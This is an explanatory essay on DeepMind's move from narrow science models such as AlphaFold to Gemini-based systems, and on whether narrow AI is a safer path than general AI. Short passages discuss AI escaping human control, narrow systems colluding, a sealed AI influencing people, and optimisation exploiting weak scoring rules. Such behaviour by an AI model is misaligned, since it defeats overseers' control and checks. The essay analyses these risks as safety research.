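# Google DeepMind's Gemini-based science systems and the distinction between narrow and general AI

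## DeepMind's move from specialised science models to Gemini

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Outside computing, it is best known for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its researchers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is a narrow model, which means that DeepMind trained it for one task and it can do very little else. Since 2023, a growing part of the laboratory's scientific work has come from systems built around Gemini, a general model that Google trained on broad data and that the public also uses to draft emails and write computer code. This shift is relevant to the claim, often made in discussions of AI policy, that AI built for specific scientific problems yields much of the technology's benefit at lower risk than general AI.

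### Some notions from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts with the parameters set more or less at random. A program gives the network an example with a known answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many such corrections, the network gives good outputs for inputs it was not trained on. Its abilities depend heavily on its training examples. A network trained only on protein sequences paired with protein shapes can predict a shape from a sequence, but users cannot even ask it about anything else.

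A large language model is also a neural network, but it is trained on text. It learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in passages from an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. This too is formally a single task, but people write about nearly everything, so a network that predicts text well has to pick up grammar, facts, programming conventions and much of what a mathematical argument looks like. Users can put almost any request into words, so one model can do many unrelated jobs. Gemini is a large language model that also handles images, sound and video. Developers call the most capable general models of the day frontier models.

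Reinforcement learning trains a program using scores instead of correct answers. The program tries something, a rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way, as Hassabis explained in an April 2026 interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. AlphaZero began with the rules of the game and random moves, and played 100,000 games against itself. DeepMind then trained a second version on the record of which moves had led to wins, had that version play, and repeated the cycle. After sixteen or seventeen rounds, AlphaZero had gone from random play to playing better than the world champion. Developers now apply the same method to language models. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a program, an automatic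 check picks out those that succeed, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

All of this happens before anyone uses the model, but a developer can also use more computation while the model is answering. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did both. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many to examine. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) explains that AlphaGo learned in training which moves were plausible, and during the game a search procedure followed only those lines and chose the best. A language model can use the extra computation to write out long reasoning before its final answer or to make several attempts side by side. Deep Think, a mode of Gemini, explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Each answer takes longer and costs more money, but the model's parameters stay the same.

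### AlphaFold 2, the older approach at its best

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and requires costly equipment. For fifty years, researchers had tried to compute the shape from the sequence. Checking every possible shape is not feasible, because an average protein could in principle take roughly 10<sup>300</sup> of them.

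DeepMind's solution, AlphaFold 2, learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over the previous three or four decades. According to Hassabis and Manyika, this was only just enough data for the network to learn the constraints on how proteins fold. Once trained, AlphaFold 2 could produce a plausible structure for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. Its predictions were accurate enough for experimentalists to use, though Hassabis grants that they are approximations and may not be perfect.

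AlphaFold's speed mattered almost as much as its accuracy. Earlier programs could take days to predict the structure of one protein, so their developers ran servers that took requests from biologists. Hassabis told Abram that during a planning meeting in 2021 he calculated that, at one protein every ten seconds, DeepMind could predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins within a year. A single machine would take about 63 years at that rate, so the plan needed only some dozens of machines running in parallel. DeepMind dropped the idea of a request service, made the 200 million predictions over a year and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put them in a free database. According to Hassabis, more than three million researchers now use AlphaFold.

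Hassabis and Manyika list three things DeepMind looks for when choosing scientific problems for this approach: a very large space of possible solutions, enough data (or a simulator to generate more) for a network to learn the structure of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the energy of a physical system. Protein folding met all three conditions, largely because biologists had spent decades collecting the data.

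AlphaFold 2 predicts only the static structure of a protein. It does not design drugs, or predict how strongly a compound will bind to the protein and whether that compound will also bind to other proteins and cause side effects. DeepMind built another model, AlphaFold 3, for interactions between pairs of molecules, and in 2021 it spun out a company, Isomorphic Labs, to develop the further systems that drug discovery requires. AlphaGenome, a more recent specialised model, predicts whether a change at a single position in a DNA sequence is likely to be harmful. Each of these models handled a kind of question that earlier ones could not take as input, and each required a new research project.

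### The merger of 2023 and the Gemini programme

For most of a decade, Google had two AI research groups. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean co-founded in the United States in 2011, did its research separately, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but OpenAI turned it into a mass product with ChatGPT in November 2022, which caught Google unprepared. In April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the two groups would merge into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist.

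The reason Hassabis gives is largely a shortage of computing power. He said in an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that even Google did not have enough for two frontier projects. The merged laboratory put its people and machines into one project, Gemini. The strongest model available to its scientists was now a general one, which they could build on without first assembling their own training set.

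- December 2023: FunSearch paired a general language model, older than Gemini, with a program that scored its suggestions, and found new constructions for a problem in pure mathematics.
- July 2024: AlphaProof, trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs that a computer can verify, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with the help of a companion system for geometry.
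- February 2025: Google announced Co-Scientist, in which several copies of Gemini with different roles propose and rank research hypotheses.
- May 2025: Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to rewrite computer programs and keeps the versions that score best.
- July 2025: Gemini, running in an advanced version of its Deep Think mode, reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.
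- May 2026: Google presented a group of research tools as Gemini for Science, which Hassabis discussed the day after closing the company's I/O conference keynote with Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)*.

AlphaProof is the closest to DeepMind's older, specialised approach. In most of the other systems, a general model generates ideas and a surrounding procedure separates the good ones from the bad. Hassabis described the aim similarly to Abram, saying that models like Gemini capture language and much of the world but still need a component on top that searches and reasons. He expects progress over the next few years to come from combining these models with the ideas behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

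The laboratory's organisation has changed along with its systems. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year, and that almost a quarter of those it had employed full time had left the laboratory. Jumper was leaving for Anthropic, a rival developer of general models, after working on a Google team that was trying to improve its AI's coding. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the laboratory's science work, said that for nine years it had organised projects around grand challenges with concrete goals. "The strategy has evolved," he added. The laboratory is now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

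The Decoder reports that although some of the AlphaFold researchers joined projects built on Gemini, others moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Its conclusion that DeepMind is abandoning the older approach therefore seems too strong. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, published in Scientific American, Randolph offers the less dramatic explanation that AlphaFold had largely accomplished what its makers built it to do and researchers elsewhere were already carrying the work forward. Work on specialised models continues, but it no longer sets the laboratory's overall direction.

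### Hassabis on leaving AI in the lab

Hassabis led Google DeepMind throughout this period, until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He has said more than once that he would have preferred another course. In the best-known version, from a summer 2025 interview with The Guardian, he said that if the choice had been his, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer and DeepMind would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that." Crouse (2025) reported the remark at the time in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. Abram read it back to him in April 2026, and he agreed that her account of the change matched how it had felt from the inside.

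Hassabis's plan had two parts. First, he wanted the best scientists to work together on the last stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* quotes him describing this as "a kind of CERN-like effort", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and staff jointly. The scientists would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, and he accepted that this might have taken one or two decades longer. Second, the public could have benefited in the meantime from specialised systems, "many types of AlphaFolds and Isomorphics", which could have produced cures, new materials or new sources of energy.

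Things went differently, he said, because language turned out to be much easier than researchers had expected. He and his colleagues had thought it would take one to three more breakthroughs, but transformers with some reinforcement learning were enough. ChatGPT then set off a commercial race, and rivalry between the United States and China added to the pressure. Hassabis was divided about the race. He told Abram that progress is faster this way, that society can get used to AI in stages, and that no amount of in-house testing can replace millions of people trying a system out. Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* nonetheless presented the interview as an admission that the race had been a mistake.

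The slow, collaborative effort he describes was itself a way of building general AI, and he called AGI its "final goal", so the remark does not imply a wish that the field had kept to narrow tools. This is consistent with what he told Fortune about DeepMind's origins: the company set out in 2010 to be the first to build AGI, with science as its main application. After his change of role, he gave the same order in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, saying that intelligence should be solved first and then everything else. He also told Mint that he now expects AGI within two to three years.

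His objection, then, is to the pace and the commercial setting. He told Abram that the narrow systems in his plan might use the general algorithms that researchers were developing for AGI, so even in his preferred history, tools like AlphaFold might have drawn on work towards general AI.

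## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and the argument that uses them

People who write about AI policy usually call AlphaFold narrow and Gemini general, and the labels are mostly clear for those two systems. They are less clear for a system such as AlphaEvolve, in which a general model does one restricted job. "Narrow" can refer to the model, to the job, or to the limits on what happens to the results, and an argument that works for one of these meanings may fail for another.

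The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives definitions close to common usage. Developers have to retrain a narrow system before it can do anything new, whereas a general-purpose system can pick up new tasks while in use. He thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow on the grounds that they are trained to predict words. Prediction itself requires many abilities, and developers also train the models on people's feedback about many kinds of work, which makes them more general.

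The difference matters to Aguirre because it affects how predictable a system is. He separates a system's scope (the subjects it covers), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results (the particular outputs). A strong chess program makes moves that no human could have predicted, but it only plays chess, so only its results are unpredictable. With a general model, all three can be unpredictable. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, picked up abilities in training that its developers did not intend or expect.

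Aguirre treats these categories as points on a continuous scale, and some systems are hard to place on it. His examples of general-purpose AI include MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without being given the rules. The learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that plays chess cannot play Go.

### Five senses of "narrow"

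It helps to keep five properties of a system apart:

- Training data: whether the developers trained the model on one kind of data or on many.
- Range of ability: what the model could do if someone asked, including things that have nothing to do with its current job.
- Task in deployment: what the operator has set the system up to do.
- Checkable output: whether someone can test a result by a procedure that does not require trusting the system that produced it.
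- Action before a check: how much the system does before a person or an independent program reviews it.

AlphaFold, AlphaGo and Gemini, taken here as a plain chat assistant, compare as follows.

| | AlphaFold | AlphaGo | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Protein sequences and structures | Games of Go, by human experts and by the program itself | Text, code, images, sound and video |
| Range of ability | Predicting protein structures | Playing Go | Unrelated tasks in most subjects |
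| Task in deployment | Turning a sequence into a structure | Choosing the next move | Whatever the user asks |
| Checkable output | Yes, but by slow experiments | The rules settle who won, but a single move is hard to judge | Depends on the request |
| Action before a check | None, as it only returns a prediction | Plays every move at once, but only on the board | Little in plain chat, more with access to other software |

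AlphaGo is narrow in its data, range and task, but it actively picks moves to win, and each move takes effect before anyone has judged it. In their conversation, Hassabis and Manyika bring up move 37 of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which went outside human strategy and helped AlphaGo win. Nobody watching had a procedure for checking the move when AlphaGo played it. This did no harm because AlphaGo could affect only the board.

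AlphaFold takes no actions, but its predictions are harder to check than its reputation suggests. Its public database holds more than a thousand predictions for every structure that biologists had worked out when DeepMind trained it, so experimenters can have individually tested only a small fraction of the predictions. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score, which users find helpful, but the same network produces both, so relying on the score still means trusting the system.

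Gemini's place in the last two rows varies. A user can test a program Gemini has written by running it, but has no comparable test for its career advice. Depending on the software around it, the same Gemini model can be at either end of a spectrum that Aguirre describes. Passive tools, at one end, provide information and leave the action to the user, while autonomous agents, at the other, act with little oversight.

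### The safer-path argument in four premises

The case for specialised scientific AI as a lower-risk route than general AI, or the safer-path argument for short, has four premises:

- Limited ability: the system can do little outside its task.
- Checking: people can test its outputs before anyone relies on them.
- Limited action: the system changes nothing in the world by itself.
- Separability: the scientific benefits do not require anyone to build general AI, and pursuing them does not speed general AI up.

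Limited ability means that the model can do only a narrow range of things. This is the only lasting protection if someone steals the model or its owner decides to sell it for another purpose. Developers usually achieve it by training the model on narrow data. Giving a model a narrow task is not enough, because the operator can change the task without retraining the model.

Checking requires outputs that can be checked and people who check them. A fixed task makes this easier because someone can write the test in advance. How limited a system's action is depends on how far it goes before a check, and that depends mostly on the permissions its operator grants.

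Separability requires a narrow model, because nobody can build a science tool around Gemini until Gemini exists. But a narrow model satisfies only half of the premise, because work on it might still speed up general AI by producing better algorithms or by attracting money and researchers to the field. No property of the finished system rules this out.

Most people would call AlphaEvolve or Co-Scientist a specialised scientific tool because it is deployed on a narrow task, but that is not enough to satisfy any of the four premises.

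Some of the premises can partly substitute for one another. A model with wide abilities may be acceptable if it cannot act and people check everything it produces, and a system that acts without supervision may be acceptable if it can do very little. Separability has no such substitute. If that premise is false, a government that backs AI for science because it fears general AI will get general AI anyway.

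### Why a clear objective makes checking possible

Hassabis looks for scientific problems that have a huge search space, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. In his account, the objective guides the search by showing which of the model's proposed candidates are worth pursuing. The same objective can also be used to check the model's output, although Hassabis does not make this connection himself.

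An objective in this sense is a rule that takes a candidate solution and returns a number. Anyone with the rule can apply it to the finished answer and should get the same number, without knowing how the system found the answer or whether the system is reliable in general. A huge space makes the search difficult, and a network learns from data where to look, but neither of these other two conditions shows whether a particular answer is good.

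Checking a solution can also be much faster than finding one. Filling in a hard sudoku may take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a minute. In the P versus NP problem, computer scientists ask whether a computer can always find a solution quickly if it can check one quickly. Nobody has proved the answer, but Hassabis suspects that it is no, which would mean that the gap is unavoidable for some problems. Problems that are hard to solve but quick to check are good ones for a powerful but untrusted system, because its users can quickly verify solutions they could not have found themselves.

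An objective can be clear in principle and still be hard to evaluate. A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy, so the physical objective is well defined, but calculating that energy accurately for a large molecule is extremely difficult. AlphaFold learned from known structures instead. When a protein's structure is not yet known, its prediction has to be checked in a laboratory.

A score can also miss faults in a program. If the scoring rule rewards speed and the tests of correctness are weak, a thorough search may well find a fast program that gives wrong answers. A stronger search is more likely to find such programs, so the people who write the rule carry much of the responsibility for safety.

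Some scientific work has no objective to optimize. No formula scores a hypothesis by how much it is worth exploring, for example. Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that current systems lack the creativity for it. A general model can still write hypotheses on request, which AlphaFold cannot do. Building on Gemini therefore lets DeepMind take on problems that its older criteria would have excluded, and these are often the problems for which Checking is hardest to satisfy.

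### Narrow tools

Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, a combination he identifies with AGI. His proposals include legal caps on the computation used to train and run a model, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. He wants industry to instead build what he calls Tool AI, which he describes in Keep The Future Human's chapter *Engineering the future*.

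He is least worried by systems that are strong in only one of the three respects. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo is highly capable, but narrow and easy to control. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. If a tool acts autonomously, he wants its makers to state and justify the probability that it will exceed its limits, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries.

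He defends Separability by arguing that science already has scientists, so physicists do not need an artificial physicist but would gain a great deal from better tools. He adds that many of the best systems for scientific prediction are narrow and need comparatively little computation. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and still get nearly all of the benefit, whereas a catastrophe caused by haste might be permanent.

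The strength of this argument depends on how much of science narrow tools can handle. Aguirre says the loss may be surprisingly small, but he supports this mainly with examples of what narrow systems already do well. Those examples come from problems with plenty of data and a clear objective, so they are weak evidence of how narrow tools would perform in research for which nobody has a suitable dataset.

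Aguirre requires that at least one of his three properties be missing or weak. Narrowness is one way to meet that requirement, but he would also allow general systems that only answer questions and general systems that are no better than humans. His position is therefore looser than the strict one, which permits only narrow models like AlphaFold.

### General ability delivered as bounded services

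In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that people want services from AI, such as translation or engineering design, and that even extremely capable AI can provide them without being a single agent with goals of its own. A developer can limit each service's purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. A system for studying cancer, for example, would run experiments in particular laboratories.

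His main example is translation. A perfect translator would need to know about history, chemistry, sport and human motives, because people write about all of these. Yet the task is bounded, because it only involves turning text into other text with the same meaning. Google had by then trained one network to translate between twelve language pairs, with no more parameters than its network for a single pair. Although this network only translated, it had apparently learned something about meaning in general, because its representations of sentences with the same meaning were similar, whatever their language.

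Drexler gives two reasons why such a system should stay on task. Developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, so any computation spent on something else is waste. They also develop it separately from its use, so customers get a stable product that the developers have been able to test at length. He calls the range of tasks suited to this approach an open question.

The example applies less well to systems built on Gemini than it first appears to. Google trained those networks on pairs of sentences, so they could only translate, however much they had learned. Gemini keeps its other abilities when an operator assigns it a single task, because nobody has trained them out of the model. The limits on the service come from the software around the model.

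Drexler's version also does not rely on Separability. His services include developing new AI services, and he expects the collection to expand until it amounts to general intelligence. He therefore proposes a safer way to organise general AI, whereas Aguirre hopes to avoid building AI that combines generality with high autonomy and intelligence.

### General understanding without agency

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposes keeping a model's general understanding and removing its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions available to the system. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that an AI needs all three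 to escape human control, so removing any one would deal with most of this risk.

Their design, called Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain observations, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an experiment will be dangerous, the estimate still includes some probability of danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that researchers could use such probabilities to choose experiments, without an AI that pursues goals.

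The system is meant to handle any question, so its range would be as wide as possible. It is meant to be safe because, given the theories, each answer has a single correct probability, so the system couldn't choose an output for its effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would only approximate that probability. They also say that researchers had so far tried the underlying methods only on theories from particular fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models. Scientist AI was therefore a research plan, and its safety at scale was untested.

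Bengio and colleagues write that a developer can restrict a system's intelligence by training it on limited data, or by distillation, in which a model learns one task from a more general model. They suggest that such a narrow system might safely run a robotic apparatus for drug discovery, provided its actions stay within that field, although several narrow systems could still collude. Distillation is an awkward case for the safer-path argument because the finished model satisfies Limited ability, but Separability fails, since someone had to build the general model first.

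Of these three approaches, only the strict form of "keep to narrow tools" requires a narrow model. Drexler accepts broad knowledge and limits the task, the resources and the permitted effects. Bengio and colleagues also accept broad knowledge, but they remove the goals. Having goals is separate from being general, since AlphaGo has a goal despite being narrow and Scientist AI would be general without having any. Evidence that DeepMind's science systems contain a general model therefore counts heavily against the strict position and much less against the other two.

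### Gemini behind a one-number interface

Suppose Google puts Gemini behind an interface that accepts a single whole number and returns a program for multiplying two square matrices (grids of numbers) of that size. The textbook method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications, so a program that needs fewer can be useful. AlphaEvolve has worked on this problem.

The training data and range of ability are still Gemini's, but the task is very narrow. A user who can only type "4" cannot ask for help with a cyberattack. The output is easy to check, because a separate program can compare the results with those of the textbook method and count the multiplications. The code has no effect until someone runs it. This is a bounded service in Drexler's sense, with tighter limits than a translation service, where the user can enter any sentence.

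Checking and Limited action therefore hold, as long as the operator is careful with the code. A test that checks only the answers and the number of multiplications would miss extra lines that do something else, such as send files over the internet. The operator can run the program in isolation, or ask only for a table of numbers, which cannot send files, and have a trusted program use it in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that an AI confined to a sealed computer can still influence the world through the people who interact with it.

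Limited ability does not hold, however, because the interface hides Gemini's other abilities without removing them, and anyone with direct access to the model can bypass the interface. Separability does not hold either, because Google had to build a frontier model before it could offer the service.

### AlphaFold with a purchasing account

Suppose that a laboratory connects AlphaFold to an agent that can order DNA. Commercial suppliers make DNA to a customer's specification, and a laboratory can put it into cells, which produce the corresponding protein. The agent proposes a protein sequence, AlphaFold predicts its shape, and the agent compares this with the shape the laboratory wants. The agent repeats these steps until it finds a close match, then orders the DNA. It uses the laboratory's measurements in the next round.

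AlphaFold's training data and range are as narrow as before, and it still only turns sequences into structures. But the combined system spends money and has a supplier make and ship physical material before anyone has reviewed the design, so Limited action fails. Checking also fails, because the decisive test of the predicted shape is an experiment on the protein, which the laboratory cannot make until it has the DNA.

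Bengio and colleagues describe the same kind of change as a risk for their own design. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out the answers, and feed the outcomes back in. The combined system would be an agent, even though the model inside it has no goals. In the DNA example, the surrounding software supplies the goal (the desired shape) and the means of acting on it.

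Whether Limited ability still holds depends on what the agent is. A simple program that varies sequences and keeps the best ones can only design proteins, though some proteins are dangerous. If the agent is Gemini, the combined system can do everything Gemini can, so including AlphaFold does not make it narrow. A regulator who looked only at AlphaFold's training data and range would approve the DNA-ordering system and reject the matrix service, even though people can check only the matrix service's output before it has any effect.

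## Breadth of the model: the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two programs built specially for mathematics. In 2025, it entered a version of Gemini. Because the same laboratory made both attempts on the same kind of test, comparing them helps to show the advantages and disadvantages of using a general model.

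Olympiad contestants work on six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), and they require ingenuity more than advanced knowledge. Graders mark the proof, a written argument in which each step must follow from earlier ones, so a contestant who only guesses the right answer gets little credit.

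### Lean and formal proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. The user writes a statement and the steps of its proof as code, and Lean checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Someone writing in ordinary prose might call it obvious that the sum of two even numbers is even, but a Lean proof has to derive this from the definition. If m = 2a and n = 2b for whole numbers a and b, then m + n = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. If the user mistakenly wrote 2ab instead of 2(a + b), Lean would reject the proof.

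A proof that Lean accepts is valid whether a mathematician wrote it or a program found it after many failed attempts. Few other kinds of output can be checked so rigorously. However, Lean cannot check whether the code states the problem the user intended. If the person who translated the problem left out a condition, Lean may accept a correct proof of a different problem.

The result of Lean's check can also serve as the score in reinforcement learning. The main obstacle is a shortage of data, because people have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary language.

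### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

DeepMind used Gemini to get around this shortage. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the laboratory fine-tuned a Gemini model (trained it further on one task) to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated about a million problems. Nature Asia (2025) gives a figure of 80 million formal statements in its notice about the AlphaProof paper, which Nature published in November 2025. The figures could both be right if Gemini produced many versions of each problem. A wrong translation probably did little harm, because it still gave AlphaProof a definite statement to practise on.

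AlphaProof learned from these statements much as AlphaZero learned board games. The position was whatever remained to be proved, a move was a step in the proof, and AlphaProof won when nothing remained. A language model suggested steps, and a search looked for a sequence of them that Lean would accept as a complete proof or disproof. AlphaProof then trained on each success, so it could go on to harder statements. DeepMind ran this process for weeks before the contest.

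Many Olympiad problems ask for a number or a formula, so there is nothing to prove until someone proposes an answer. AlphaProof generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one. It also continued training during the contest, generating variations of a problem and learning from the ones it could prove until it found a full solution.

AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry, combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules to deduce facts about a diagram. Geometry proofs often depend on adding a point or line that the problem does not mention, and the language model proposes these additions. On the 2024 geometry problem, it suggested a new point that forms a right angle with two existing ones, which created several pairs of similar triangles for the engine to use. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving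 it in formal language. It could also solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

Gemini therefore contributed to both systems, but less to AlphaGeometry 2. DeepMind based that system's language model on Gemini but trained it from scratch on artificial geometry data, so the model presumably shared Gemini's design without its general knowledge. Both programs worked only on formal mathematics, but AlphaProof already relied on a general model's knowledge of language, because Gemini had translated its practice problems into Lean.

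People translated the six contest problems into formal language. The two programs solved four of them, two in algebra and one each in number theory and geometry, and failed on both combinatorics problems. They solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, gave all four proofs full marks. The total of 28 points was one short of a gold medal.

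### Deep Think

On the 2024 problems, Google DeepMind had also tried a system that reasoned in ordinary language, but it reported only that the results were promising. It took the same approach to the 2025 Olympiad, using an advanced version of Gemini in Deep Think mode. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model can combine parallel lines of reasoning before giving a final answer. One line might find a useful intermediate result while another finds the overall plan, whereas a model that followed a single line would have to find both.

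Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, within the time limit for students. It solved five of the six problems completely, for 35 points. The Olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the Olympiad, said that the graders found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". The DeepMind researcher Junehyuk Jung told VentureBeat that Gemini used elementary number theory on one problem for which many contestants used graduate-level mathematics. Gemini started the sixth problem, which only five students solved, from a wrong hypothesis and did not solve it.

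An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35 on the same problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Former Olympiad medallists marked its proofs, so the result had no official certification. Still, it suggests that Google's success did not depend on anything peculiar to Gemini.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini in an advanced Deep Think mode |
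| Translation of the problems | By human experts | None |
| Language of the proofs | Lean and a special language for geometry | Ordinary mathematical language |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

The two sets of problems were not equally hard, so the general system's higher score does not by itself show that it is the better mathematician. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines this difference. By Olympiad standards, the 2025 contest had five problems of easy to medium difficulty and one that was extremely hard. That year, 84% of contestants failed to solve the hardest problem that any AI solved. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem that about 99% of contestants failed to solve.

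Gemini's clearest advantages were speed and convenience. It also covered more of mathematics with a single model, whereas DeepMind had previously needed a separate program for geometry. Its record does not show that it could solve harder problems than AlphaProof.

### How specialised was the 2025 system?

Google prepared this version of Gemini for the contest with extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems to its instructions. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that the model also had more thinking time.

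Other versions of Gemini did much worse on the same six problems. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 32% of the points in a test by the MathArena project, which selected the best of 32 attempts. The Deep Think version that Google released to subscribers earned 61%, a bronze-medal score, by Google's assessment. The Olympiad version earned 83%. Something in its preparation or added computation evidently helped a great deal, but we can't tell which part from these scores.

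In a statement that The Decoder added to its article, the DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system could reach the same score without access to Olympiad problems or special instructions for the contest. If so, the collection of solutions and the hints were unnecessary. His statement does not cover the extra reinforcement learning, which may have been more important.

Outsiders cannot easily check the claim. The Olympiad's organisers confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but Luong and Lockhart note that this review did not cover the system, its processes or the underlying model. The public therefore has only Google's account of how the model produced its proofs and what it could do without the extra help.

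The hints and curated solutions affect how impressive Gemini's gold medal is, but they matter less to the safer-path argument. That argument requires a model with Limited ability, and extra training in mathematics does not normally remove what a model has already learned about other subjects. Gemini had learned from text about nearly everything before it started on theorem-proving, so it would have been general with or without the extra preparation. AlphaProof, by contrast, could not have done anything useful with a request for legal advice.

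In September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). It solved one optimisation problem that no university team solved. This is direct but modest evidence of the model's breadth, because Google may have prepared that version differently from the Olympiad version, and programming is closely related to mathematics. Heavy training on one subject can also make a model worse at others, and Google has not published tests of the Olympiad version on unrelated work. Even so, it would be surprising if a few months of training on mathematics had made Gemini as narrow as AlphaProof.

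The two approaches were also connected. Epoch AI reports that, according to a senior Google DeepMind official, AlphaProof generated training data for Deep Think, a later version of Gemini. Gemini had earlier supplied AlphaProof's practice problems. AlphaGeometry may have contributed too, although Google has not confirmed it. Gemini solved the 2025 geometry problem with ideas that AlphaGeometry also uses, such as cyclic quadrilaterals (four-sided figures whose corners lie on one circle), while OpenAI's model turned the figure into coordinates and calculated.

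### Epoch AI's tests of the public version

Google commissioned Epoch AI to evaluate the version of Deep Think that subscribers could use, and Epoch AI kept editorial control of the report. That version was a variation of the Olympiad model, so the system that won gold may not share all of its weaknesses. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems by hand in the Gemini app, where the model could run code and search the web.

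The largest test was FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own set of 350 problems, which range from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research. Deep Think solved 29% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 10% of those in the fourth and hardest tier. Both scores were records at the time, but it solved only about half of the problems even in the easiest tier. Epoch AI attributed the progress mainly to wider knowledge of mathematics and more accurate calculation, and saw less evidence of creativity.

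FrontierMath problems require a short final answer, which a program can compare with the correct one. This makes marking easy, but a correct answer is only weak evidence of sound reasoning. On one sample problem, Deep Think sometimes reached the right answer without proving it, by calculating the answer for small numbers, guessing the pattern and extrapolating from it.

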